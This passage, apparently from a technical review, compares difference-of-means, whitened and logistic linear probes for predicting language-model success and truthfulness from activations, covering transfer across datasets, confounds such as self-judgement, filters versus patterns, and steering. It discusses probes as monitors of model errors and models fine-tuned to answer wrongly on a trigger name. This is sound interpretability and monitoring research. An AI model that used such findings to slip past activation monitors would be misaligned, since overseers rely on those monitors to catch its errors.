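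Some information about the label can survive the removal too. He and colleagues note that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when both classes have the same average. If three successes score 1, a fourth scores −3 and four failures all score 0, both classes average 0 but the AUC is 0.75. The label may also remain predictable within subgroups. In the example with geography and sports questions, δ mostly encodes the topic, so projecting it out leaves 98% of the gap between successes and failures within each topic. When He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray embeddings, it remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

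Lee and colleagues have better evidence for a mean shift. A small neural network trained on the full activations scored within 0.002 of the penalised probe in all nine combinations, so non-linear structure seems to add little. The main variances were also almost the same in both classes. A stronger test would train a non-linear classifier after removing δ, because the theorem covers only linear predictors.

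### The model's own answers

Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot to test whether their direction also works on text the model writes itself. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 examples from TruthfulQA (447 factual, 370 hallucinated). The best AUC on paired text from the dataset was 0.943, but applying δ from the paired text to the model's own answers gave an AUC of 0.477. With this many examples, the standard error is about 0.02, so the result is consistent with guessing and rules out all but a very weak signal in the right direction. The cosine between this δ and one computed from the generated answers was −0.095, so the two directions were nearly orthogonal.

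The pilot doesn't report how well the second direction predicts errors in the generated answers, so we don't know whether the model's own errors have a different linear signal or hardly any. In either case, a high AUC on supplied text isn't evidence that a direction can predict the model's success. The methods might also rank differently on generated answers.

One reason is that success is usually harder to predict, and errors in estimating the covariance hurt prediction more when the signal is weak. With 10,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, full whitening without shrinkage lowers the AUC by about 0.10 when the best possible value is 0.921, but by about 0.13 when it is 0.80. Sadeghi and Becker also generally used larger ridges for labels based on each model's answers than for truthfulness. A larger ridge brings the whitened direction closer to δ, so the methods may differ less when the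 label is success.

Studies that use success labels mostly fit just one of the methods:

- Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used δ for trivia, and *CLUE* (2025) compares a new attempt with the average successful and failed attempts over all layers.
- Di Cicco and Lugoloobi's group used logistic probes for code and mathematics.
- *Detection Without Correction* predicts whether greedy answers to 500 trivia questions are right, using a logistic probe after PCA. It also computes a difference of means, but only for steering.

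Miglani and colleagues come closest to comparing the methods. They mainly used δ, but for the final layer of DiffuCoder they also describe a logistic regression and a small neural network. They give one linear AUC for that layer, 0.838, without separate figures for δ and logistic regression. The neural network did no better than their best linear probe.

A comparison on success labels should also include the model's confidence in its own answer, because a small difference between two directions matters little if this simpler score predicts success better than both. In *Detection Without Correction*, whichmeasures confidence as the average token probability, the probe had a higher AUC than confidence only in the two smallest models. In the other five, confidence had the higher AUC by 0.023 to 0.101, even though the probe's AUC was the best from five token positions. However, confidence is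 available only once the model has started to answer, so it can't replace a direction read at the end of the prompt.

### Data, settings and cost

Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer one method over another. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one GPU to cross-validate a logistic probe at every layer with 5,000 examples. The number of settings to tune matters more, especially when labels are few. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which separates human-written from model-written text, avoids tuning by using LDA with the Ledoit–Wolf formula. Settings are also a problem when researchers want to interpret the direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves logistic probes out of its main analysis because their direction depends on the penalty.

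| | Difference of means | Whitened mean difference | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Tens to hundreds of examples if most variation lies in a few directions | Hundreds or more with a tuned ridge; many times the number of coordinates without one | Hundreds or more with a strong penalty |
| Settings | None, apart from whether to standardise | Ridge λ or shrinkage γ | Penalty α, class weights, and when the optimiser stops |
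| Cost | Two averages | A d × d covariance matrix, or a system with one row per example | Repeated passes over the data for each penalty |
| Output | A score | A score, which gives log-odds after adding a constant if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance | A probability, which may need recalibration |
| Typical failure | Noisy high-variance coordinates dominate the score | Too small a ridge magnifies errors in low-variance directions | Too weak a penalty fits noise in the training examples |

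## When the task changes or the labels are confounded

Whitening and logistic regression often predict success better than the difference of means δ on new examples from the dataset they were fitted on, because they use the covariance of the activations to cancel noise. The noise may be different on another dataset, and δ sometimes predicts better there. With all three methods, the direction may track something that correlated with success in the training data, such as an easy topic or the model's confidence in its answer, instead of success itself. Testing on another dataset can expose this problem.

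### When the noise changes

In the earlier example with δ = (2, 1) and variances of 9 and 0.25, the whitened direction Σ⁻¹δ is (0.22, 4), which relies almost entirely on the low-variance second coordinate. Suppose we apply this direction to new data where the gaps between the classes are the same but the second coordinate has a larger variance v. The whitened score then has a gap of 4.44 and a variance of 0.44 + 16v. The score from δ has a gap of 5 and a variance of 36 + v, so v hardly affects it.

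The table gives the AUCs. The ridge of 4.6 equals the average training variance, and the last column recomputes Σ⁻¹δ from the new data.

| Variance v in the new data | Σ⁻¹δ from training | With a ridge of 4.6 | δ | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (as in training) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

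δ overtakes the whitened direction when v reaches about 1.8, seven times its training value. At v = 9 both coordinates are equally noisy, so δ is the best direction. The ridge gives up a lot of AUC on the original data but is close to the best possible at v = 4. Cross-validation on the training data would not choose such a large ridge, because it favours whatever works best when the noise stays the same.

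Cancelling shared noise carries a similar risk. In the example with two coordinates whose correlation is 0.9, the whitened direction subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first. If the correlation falls below 0.45 in the new data, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes. With no correlation, the whitened direction's AUC drops from 0.95 to 0.70, while the AUC of δ stays at 0.76.

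δ isn't always the safer choice, however. If the first coordinate's variance rises from 9 to 36 and the second's stays at 0.25, the AUC of δ falls from 0.72 to 0.62, while the whitened direction only falls from 0.93 to 0.90. A direction suffers when noise increases in the coordinates it relies on. An unpenalised logistic probe with plenty of Gaussian training data would have the same AUCs as Σ⁻¹δ in all these cases.

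### Medical questions in four registers

Mishra and colleagues also tested how well δ and a logistic probe work when the writing style changes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite their MedQA medical exam questions and the supplied answers in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, the shorthand of clinical notes, and colloquial internet language. They fitted both methods only on the textbook versions, again to predict whether the supplied answer was correct.

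The table gives AUCs averaged over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, calculated from the published figures. The researchers read the activations at the end of the question and, separately, at the first token of the model's answer.

| Register | Logistic, end of question | δ, end of question | Logistic, first answer token | δ, first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
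| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Average | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.652 | 0.679 |

At the end of the question, δ and the logistic probe have nearly the same overall average, but δ does better on clinical notes in all four models and slightly worse on average in each of the other registers. At the first answer token, the logistic probe clearly beats δ on textbook prose but trails it by a much larger margin on clinical notes.

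The end-of-question figures for the three new registers include rewritten versions of the training questions, which makes the transfer look easier than it is. On the 100 held-out questions alone, δ led by 0.070 on clinical notes. Moving from textbook prose to the other registers lowered AUC by an average of 0.095 for the logistic probe and 0.075 for δ. Since δ started about 0.02 lower, the two ended almost equal on average.

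This comparison may favour the logistic probe. Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to choose its layer separately for each register, whereas δ, according to their appendix, used the best textbook layer for every register. When they chose the logistic probe's layer on textbook questions alone, as anyone without labels in the new register would have to, its average drop was 0.160.

The researchers suggest that the L2 penalty ties the logistic probe too closely to textbook prose. This seems unlikely, because a stronger penalty moves the probe towards δ, which did better on the clinical notes. A penalty that is too weak is a more plausible cause. With 800 training examples and 2,304 to 4,096 coordinates, a weakly penalised probe could separate the classes using low-variance coordinates, whose noise may well change when the text consists of abbreviations.

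More varied training data also helped. When the researchers spread the 400 training questions over all four registers, the logistic probe's AUC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three new registers and fell by at most 0.033 on textbook prose.

Changing the source of the questions lowered the logistic probe's AUC more than changing the register did. The AUC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and by 0.21, to 0.561, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers gave an AUC of 0.559. When Claude rewrote the answers too, the AUC was 0.727. The probe may therefore rely partly on how Claude phrases right and wrong answers, although the experiment can't separate this from other effects of the rewriting.

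### Training on easy problems, testing on hard ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) gave early evidence that δ generalises well. They fine-tuned models to judge addition equations as one of two characters would. If the prompt mentions Alice, the models judge correctly. If it mentions Bob, they accept a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so they accept 3 + 29 = 42 and reject 3 + 29 = 32.

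The main test fits a direction on easy equations with Alice in the prompt and applies it to hard equations with Bob in the prompt. An equation is easy if its smaller number has at most two digits and hard if that number has at least four. The label is always whether the equation is correct. The model's output agrees with this label in the training data, so a direction could track either one, but the output and the label diverge when Bob is in the prompt.

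Averaged over models and prompt formats, the AUC was 0.81 for δ, 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for LDA, the whitened mean difference. δ had the highest AUC in all three groups of prompt formats. But Mallen and Belrose used one fixed penalty for logistic regression, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap. They also used the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing on the training distribution was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule can select different layers for different methods, so the gap may not be due to the directions alone.

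The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a similar weakness in LDA. It compares eight methods on Llama 2 13B, using 18 datasets of right and wrong answers or statements. LDA was more accurate than δ on the dataset it was fitted on but less accurate on the others, and a *Geometry of Truth* author reported the same pattern in a comment. The single best probe was a difference of means, which reached 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probes fitted on each test set. Apart from LDA, however, the methods differed little on average. The post's author fitted each probe on 400 questions, far fewer than the model's 5,120 coordinates, so errors in the estimated covariance may have contributed to LDA's poor transfer.

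### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Cosine similarity, which researchers often use to compare directions from different datasets, can be misleading. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.01. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine similarity of only 0.20, but they give nearly identical scores because the coordinate on which they differ barely varies.

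Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that takes this into account. For a direction w from the old dataset and a reference direction r fitted on the new one, it is

MCS = wᵀTr / √(wᵀTw × rᵀTr),

where T is the total covariance of the new activations. This is the correlation between the two directions' scores on the new data. In the small example it is 0.999.

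The measure is closely related to AUC. Suppose the new dataset has equally many successes and failures, and r is its whitened direction Σ⁻¹δ. Let s be the separation d′ that w achieves on the new data, and D the highest possible separation. The earlier formula for the total covariance gives Tr = (1 + D²/4)δ. Substituting this into the definition gives

MCS = (s/D) × √((1 + D²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

As D grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²). For Gaussian scores, the AUC of w is Φ(s/√2). Both curves rise steeply at first and then level off, so the AUC plotted against the limit is nearly a straight line with a slope of about 0.564.

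| s | MCS for large D | AUC | 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with logistic probes for ten truthfulness datasets. A linear fit on MCS explained 98% of the variance in AUC on new datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 44% for ordinary cosine similarity. With other layers, models and kinds of label, R² was always above 0.93 for MCS and as low as 0.06 for ordinary cosine similarity.

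R² fell to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes. The formula requires the reference r to be close to the best linear direction for the new data, and the difference of means δ can be far from it. Using a whitened or logistic direction as r fixes this. The old direction w can still be a δ, because the formula allows w to be any vector.

The relation also breaks down under three other conditions:

- Using the within-class covariance Σ in place of T makes MCS equal to s/D, which doesn't level off as AUC does. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83.
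- Unequal class sizes make the line steeper. In a simulation in which the rarer class made up between 50% and 0.4% of the examples, one line for all the datasets had an R² of 0.84.
- If D is small, the slope depends on D. In simulations with D between 0.1 and 2, R² was 0.67.

Small values of D matter for predicting success. In the researchers' data, D was always above 20, so the reference separated the classes almost perfectly. If the best possible AUC is 0.80 and there is enough data to estimate the covariance well, D is only 1.19. An MCS of 0.5 then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65, compared with 0.79 when D is large.

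MCS can't replace a test on the new task, because fitting the reference requires labels from that task, and those labels can be used to measure the AUC of w directly. MCS is more useful for explaining why a direction does or doesn't transfer. A large angle between two directions is weak evidence that they rank examples differently. For example, the evidence that the trivia direction fails on GSM8K is its AUC there, not its angle to the GSM8K direction.

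### Topic as a confound

A direction can also fail because the training labels were confounded, meaning another property of the examples varied with success. In the earlier example with geography and sports questions, the model does better on geography, and δ is (2.5, 0.5). The first coordinate encodes only the topic, and the second helps predict success within each topic. Suppose the noise within each topic has standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 in the two coordinates. The topic coordinate then has a within-class variance of 8.5, mostly because both classes contain both topics, and Σ⁻¹δ is (0.29, 2).

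The table compares the AUCs of these directions with that of a third, which averages a separate δ from each topic.

| Test questions | δ | Σ⁻¹δ | Average of one δ per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Geography only | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Success rates of the two topics swapped | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Whitening handles this confound much better than δ. Topic varies a lot within each class, so whitening reduces its weight, and the remaining weight roughly matches how well topic predicts success. That weight helps on the original mix and hurts when the success rates are swapped, for example because the probe is used to predict the success of a model that is better at sports. The per-topic average gives topic no weight, which lowers AUC somewhat on the original mix but makes the ranking independent of the topics' success rates.

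Difficulty is probably the most common confound of this kind. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used activations to predict human difficulty ratings of competition problems, with a rank correlation of up to 0.88.

### Correctness and self-judgement

A model's belief about its own answer usually agrees with whether the answer is correct, so a direction fitted to correctness labels might track the belief instead of correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by looking at cases where they disagree. The labels are for the models' own answers to mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film character.

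Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For these, Lu picked one answer of each kind at random and then asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. A pair stayed in the data only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. This produces four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
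|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

Lu read the activation at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief. The key comparison is between groups B and C, because a direction that tracks correctness should score B higher, while one that tracks self-judgement should score C higher.

A direction fitted only to correctness labels can fail this test. For example, suppose endorsement raises the first coordinate by 3 and correctness raises the second by 1. If the model endorses 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, δ is (0.4 × 3, 1) = (1.2, 1). An average wrong answer that the model endorses (group C) has activation (3, 0) and scores 3.6, while an average correct answer that it doesn't endorse (group B) has activation (0, 1) and scores only 1.

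To separate the two effects, Lu computed two further directions from the group averages:

- self-judgement direction: [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]/2
- correctness direction: [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]/2

Each direction comes from comparing groups that differ in one property and share the other. In the small example, the directions are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the correctness direction ranks B above C.

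Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on groups B and C from the other. The table gives AUCs averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the way through each model. The last column is one minus the published figure, because the published figure measures the opposite ranking.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, predicting self-judgement | Correctness direction, predicting correctness | δ, predicting correctness |
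|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films → mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Films → mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
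| OLMo 3 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

In all eight tests, δ followed the model's judgement when that judgement conflicted with correctness. The correctness direction did only slightly better than δ in most of them, although Lu had designed it to exclude self-judgement. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no label doesn't record how firmly the model endorses an answer. If the model endorses its correct answers more firmly than its wrong ones, a comparison of endorsed answers still includes a difference in belief.

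When Lu fitted the correctness direction on some questions and tested it on others from the same subject, it was above chance in only one of eight cases (Llama on mathematics, with an AUC of 0.693), so the change of subject doesn't explain the failure. Length and fluency don't explain it either, because the self-judgement direction still had the higher AUC in all eight cross-subject tests after adjustment for the answer's length and average log-probability.

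The activations contain some information about correctness beyond the model's judgement of its own answers. In an analysis of all four groups that compared answers to the same question, correct answers scored higher on the correctness direction than incorrect answers that the model had judged the same way. But the scores differed two to four times as much between endorsed and unendorsed answers as between correct and incorrect ones.

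Despite these results, δ may still predict success well on ordinary attempts. Lu selected questions with both right and wrong answers and with confident judgements, then tested only the conflicts. Where the model's judgement is usually right, a direction that tracks that judgement can have a high AUC. The direction will still fail on confident mistakes, which are often the most important for a monitor to catch.

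All of Lu's directions are unwhitened differences of means. In the small example, whitening would help if the activations represented correctness clearly. If both coordinates have added noise with variance 0.25, Σ⁻¹δ is (0.59, 4), and B scores 4 while C scores 1.8. If the variance in the correctness coordinate is 4, its weight falls to 0.25 and C again scores higher. Testing whitened and logistic directions on groups B and C would show which case is closer to real activations.

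### What each method can remove

| Confound | Difference of means | Whitened mean difference | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation unrelated to success | Leaves it in the score as noise | Suppresses it if the covariance stays the same | Suppresses it, but less with a strong penalty |
| Topic, difficulty or length that partly predicts success | Absorbs it in proportion to the gap between the class averages | Keeps roughly as much as helps prediction on the training mix | Much like whitening, but closer to δ with a strong penalty |
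| The model's self-judgement | Absorbed it in Lu's tests | Should reduce it if correctness has a clear signal of its own | Should reduce it under the same condition |
| A property of all successes and no failures | Absorbs it | Absorbs it, often with a large weight | Absorbs it |

If every success is short and every failure is long, the labels can't show which property to track, and only better data can remove the confound. Whitening can make this worse because it gives more weight to properties that vary little within each class. Near-perfect confounds have similar effects. One probe in the medical study gave a probability of almost zero to a correct answer saying that a drug was *not* the likely cause of a symptom. The researchers suggest that the probe confused negation with error because most of its training examples were affirmative, and that adding correct negative statements could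 help.

Paired examples can remove many other confounds, as in the within-question difference of means. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which share their topic and sentence form. The equivalent pair for a model's own success is a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. Lu's data had this form, so effects of topic and difficulty shared by both answers cancelled in δ. Self-judgement remained because it differed between the two answers. Removing it would require training pairs in which the model endorses both answers or rejects both.

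At the end of the prompt, where comparing attempts at the same question can't help, researchers can match different questions by topic, length and difficulty for humans, or balance these properties between successes and failures. This controls only for properties they have thought of and can measure.

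## What a predictive direction says about the model

A high held-out AUC shows that activations contain information about success. It doesn't show that the direction's largest entries mark where the model represents success, because the best predictor may give a large weight to a coordinate that only cancels noise. It also doesn't show that adding the direction to the activations (steering) would make the model succeed more often. In steering experiments, some directions that predicted very well barely changed the model's behaviour, while some that predicted poorly changed it a lot.

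### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with linear classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues (2014) proposed distinguishing filters from patterns, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to neural networks. A *filter* is the direction whose score best predicts a variable, and a *pattern* is the direction in which activations move when the variable changes. Regressing the label on all coordinates at once gives the filter, while regressing each coordinate on the label separately gives the pattern. For success labels, the filter is Σ⁻¹δ and the pattern is δ.

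Suppose activations have two coordinates,

h₁ = y + t + e and h₂ = t/2,

where y is the success label, t is the length of the question relative to the average, and e is noise. Length has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to success, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The second coordinate has the same distribution for successes and failures, so its AUC is 0.5. The first has a gap of 1 and a within-class variance of 4 + 1 = 5, which gives an AUC of 0.62. But h₁ − 2h₂ = y + e contains no trace of length, and its AUC is 0.76. The filter is therefore (1, −2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative coordinate as on the informative one.

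For example, a success with t = 3 and a failure with t = 5, both with e = 0, have activations (4, 1.5) and (5, 2.5). The first coordinate alone ranks the failure higher, but the filter scores the success 1 and the failure 0.

Someone reading the filter's weights as a map of the model might conclude that it represents failure in the second coordinate. Multiplying the filter by the within-class covariance corrects this:

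Σw = (5×1 + 2×(−2), 2×1 + 1×(−2)) = (1, 0) = δ.

This works for any δ, because ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. Multiplying by the total covariance T also gives δ up to scale, as the earlier formula for TΣ⁻¹δ shows. For any other linear probe, such as a trained logistic probe, Tw gives the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score, which shows what varies with the score better than the weights do. With a ridge, multiplying w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ by Σ̂ gives δ − λw rather than δ.

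In the example, success moves activations along (1, 0), and length moves them along (1, 0.5), about 27 degrees away. The filter is at right angles to the length direction, so length can't affect its score. But adding the filter to an activation lowers the second coordinate by 2, as much as making the question 4 units shorter would, while adding δ doesn't change that coordinate.

We can check how much of a probe's weight cancels shared noise by shuffling each coordinate separately within each class. This keeps the class averages but destroys the correlations between coordinates within each class. A logistic probe trained on the shuffled data approximates diagonal whitening, which here gives (1, 0), so the large second weight disappears.

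δ is only the pattern of success if nothing else differs between the classes. Fel and colleagues assume that the labelled variable varies independently of everything else that moves the activations. Success labels rarely meet this condition. In the earlier example with geography and sports questions, δ is mostly the pattern of the topic.

### From filter to pattern and beyond

Fel and colleagues connect the two directions through *continuum regression*, a method that Stone and Brooks published in 1990. Let r be the correlation between a direction's score and the label, and V the variance of the score. Among directions of length 1, continuum regression chooses the one that maximises

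r² × V^γ.

With γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the result is the filter. With equally common classes, r² = (wᵀδ)²/(4V), so setting γ = 1 cancels the variance and leaves (wᵀδ)²/4, which is largest along δ. As γ grows further, the variance dominates and the direction approaches the first principal component, which doesn't depend on the labels. In the example with question length, the directions are:

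| γ | Direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter) | (1, −2) | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.58) | 0.66 |
| 1 (δ) | (1, 0) | 0.62 |
| very large (first principal component) | (1, 0.40) | 0.61 |

Setting the derivative to zero shows that every direction with γ between 0 and 1 is also a ridge direction, with λ = γV/(1 − γ). Continuum regression also includes directions past δ, where the ridge family ends.

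Fel and colleagues tested this range on an image model. In their training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds always on water, so a classifier could use the background instead of the bird. They estimated a direction for the background and penalised the classifier for relying on it. A change of background moves the activations along the pattern, so a classifier that ignores the background must have weights at right angles to the pattern. A classifier with weights at right angles to the filter can still respond to the background. In the two-coordinate example, the weights (2, 1) are at right angles to the filter (1, −2) but respond to a change along the pattern (1, 0).

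The results matched this reasoning. Penalising the filter gave an accuracy of only 61% to 63% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off for γ between 1 and 2, and then fell. In the main experiments, which used the same frozen image model, penalising δ gave more than 94%. This is evidence that δ captures what a classifier would otherwise use, but it comes from image backgrounds and paired photographs that kept the bird the same. Pairs that differ only in whether a language model succeeds are hard to construct.

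### The worst-case argument for δ

The best direction for steering depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose they respond to a linear function βᵀh. Adding a vector u to h changes the function's value by βᵀu, so the most effective step of a given length is along β. Researchers usually don't know β. The table shows the effect of a step of length 1 for three possible values of β in the question-length example.

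| β | Step along δ | Step along Σ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +0.45 |
| (1, −2) | +1 | +2.24 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | −0.45 |

A step along δ has an effect with the right sign in every row. A step along the filter has a stronger effect if later layers cancel length as the filter does, but its effect has the wrong sign if they add the second coordinate instead.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, proves that this holds generally. The proof assumes that βᵀh plus a constant predicts the labels better than any constant guess, under a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, that never increases when a prediction moves towards the correct label. The labels may contain errors, or describe a concept that is only correlated with the one the model uses.

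The proof is by contradiction. Suppose βᵀδ is zero or negative, so that the average prediction for successes is no higher than for failures.

1. Replace every prediction with the average for its class. Because the loss is convex, the expected loss can't rise.
2. Replace both class averages with the overall average. This raises the prediction for successes and lowers it for failures, or leaves them unchanged, so the loss again can't rise.
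3. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor, which contradicts the assumption.

Every β that satisfies the assumption therefore has βᵀδ > 0, and any β with βᵀδ > 0 can be rescaled to satisfy it. δ is the only step direction that gives a response with the right sign for all of these βs.

The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size, because a β with an arbitrarily weak response also satisfies the assumption. Real models also process activations non-linearly, so a large step may have effects that no linear β describes.

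Success labels pose a further problem because they can also track other properties that help predict success, such as how familiar the subject is. If later layers use familiarity, adding δ is guaranteed to increase it. The model might then answer more confidently without being right more often.

### Steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tried steering the model with both directions, and with the ridge directions between them, by adding each one to the activations from the last token of the prompt onwards. Adding more of a direction usually has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more, so they compared directions at strengths with equal side effects. They measured the side effect as the average change in next-token probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

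For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the gap between the log-probability of the true answer and that of the most probable false answer. For sentiment, the prompt is part of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of positive words such as "great" against negative ones such as "terrible".

In the original runs, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on different text from the steering prompts, while in the matched runs both used the same format. A ridge of τ, the average within-class variance, was at or near the best setting for prediction in the original runs. They chose the best ridge for steering on half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half. The table gives effects relative to δ.

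| Model | Label | Ridge τ, original | Ridge τ, matched | Best ridge, original | Best ridge, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Truthfulness | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Truthfulness | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Truthfulness | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Sentiment | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
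| Gemma 3 12B | Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness in the original runs, the best predictor moved the answer gap only 21% to 64% as much as δ did. For sentiment, the best predictor (a ridge of 3τ in Llama and Qwen) worked about as well as δ, and an intermediate ridge worked 27% to 56% better. Matching the texts removed that advantage in Llama and Gemma and reduced it in Qwen, so the advantage came largely from the mismatch.

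The exception is truthfulness in Gemma, where the best predictor had a larger effect than δ in the matched run. Removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the effect of δ from 0.56 to 0.19, so the ratios are high mainly because δ had a weaker effect. In all twelve runs, including this one, the best ridge for steering was larger than the best ridge for prediction. This was also true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, label and layer.

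A direction that predicts poorly can still steer the model effectively. Gemma's δ barely predicted truthfulness, yet in the original run it moved the answer gap about as much as Qwen's δ did and more than Llama's. Strong prediction at a layer also doesn't imply that any direction there can steer the model. In Llama, the best AUC for truthfulness was 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the steering effect of δ fell from 0.333 to 0.011, even though the limit on side effects was nearly five times as high at layer 28.

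A simple calculation explains much of the difference in steering between directions. If only the part of a push along δ affects the answer, the effect depends on the cosine between the direction and δ, multiplied by the largest push the side-effect limit allows. Directions near the filter had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ and could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which isn't enough to make up for the low cosines. The calculation reproduced the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but it underestimated the effects for sentiment and for Gemma, so directions perpendicular to δ sometimes steer too.

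Filters and patterns also transfer between models in different ways. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. The map from model A to model B carries a pattern from A to B directly. Moving a filter from A to B requires the map from B to A, which converts B's activations into A's so that A's filter can score them. Truthfulness and sentiment filters moved this way kept 81% to 91% of the AUC above 0.5 that the target model's own filter achieved. When Sadeghi and Becker moved filters into Gemma with the map meant for patterns, the filters kept at most 17%.

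### Steering towards failure

The labels closest to success come from Sadeghi and Becker's PopQA experiment, in which the models could answer "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker steered along δ towards failure and compared the results with those from a random direction at the same side effect.

A wrong answer counts as an uncertain error if the model repeated it in at most two of five random attempts, and as a confident error if the model repeated it in at least four. The table gives the increase in abstentions in percentage points.

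| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, δ | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, best predictor | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, δ | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, δ | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Here the best predictor was almost as effective as δ in two of the three models. Both were more effective than the random direction, which supports a causal claim about abstention. This is weaker evidence about knowledge, because most of the failures used to compute δ were abstentions. The larger effect on uncertain errors isn't specific to δ, because random pushes also affected uncertain answers more than confident ones.

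Steering rarely produced a correct answer. Among questions where the greedy answer was wrong but a random attempt had been right, steering with δ corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the greedy answers in the three models, while steering with the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These groups contain only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences mean little. Without the random direction for comparison, however, the 11% in Llama could have looked like recovered knowledge.

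### A readable signal that didn't work as a lever

*Detection Without Correction* tested whether steering could correct a model's wrong answers to trivia questions. Its logistic probes predicted success with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73 in seven models. The researchers then added a direction at the last prompt token of one layer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

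The study describes this as steering along the probe's direction, but the vector was a difference of means. The failure therefore can't be explained by steering with probe weights, which are fitted to read a signal rather than to change it. The researchers suggest that the signal may accompany errors without causing them, or that steering at one position and one layer was the wrong intervention. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

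A rate of exactly zero is surprising, since Sadeghi and Becker's random direction corrected a few answers that were presumably close calls. The push may have had little effect on the answers. Even an effective push can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have, because it adds the same vector for every question while the correct answers differ. At best, it could change how the model uses information it already has.

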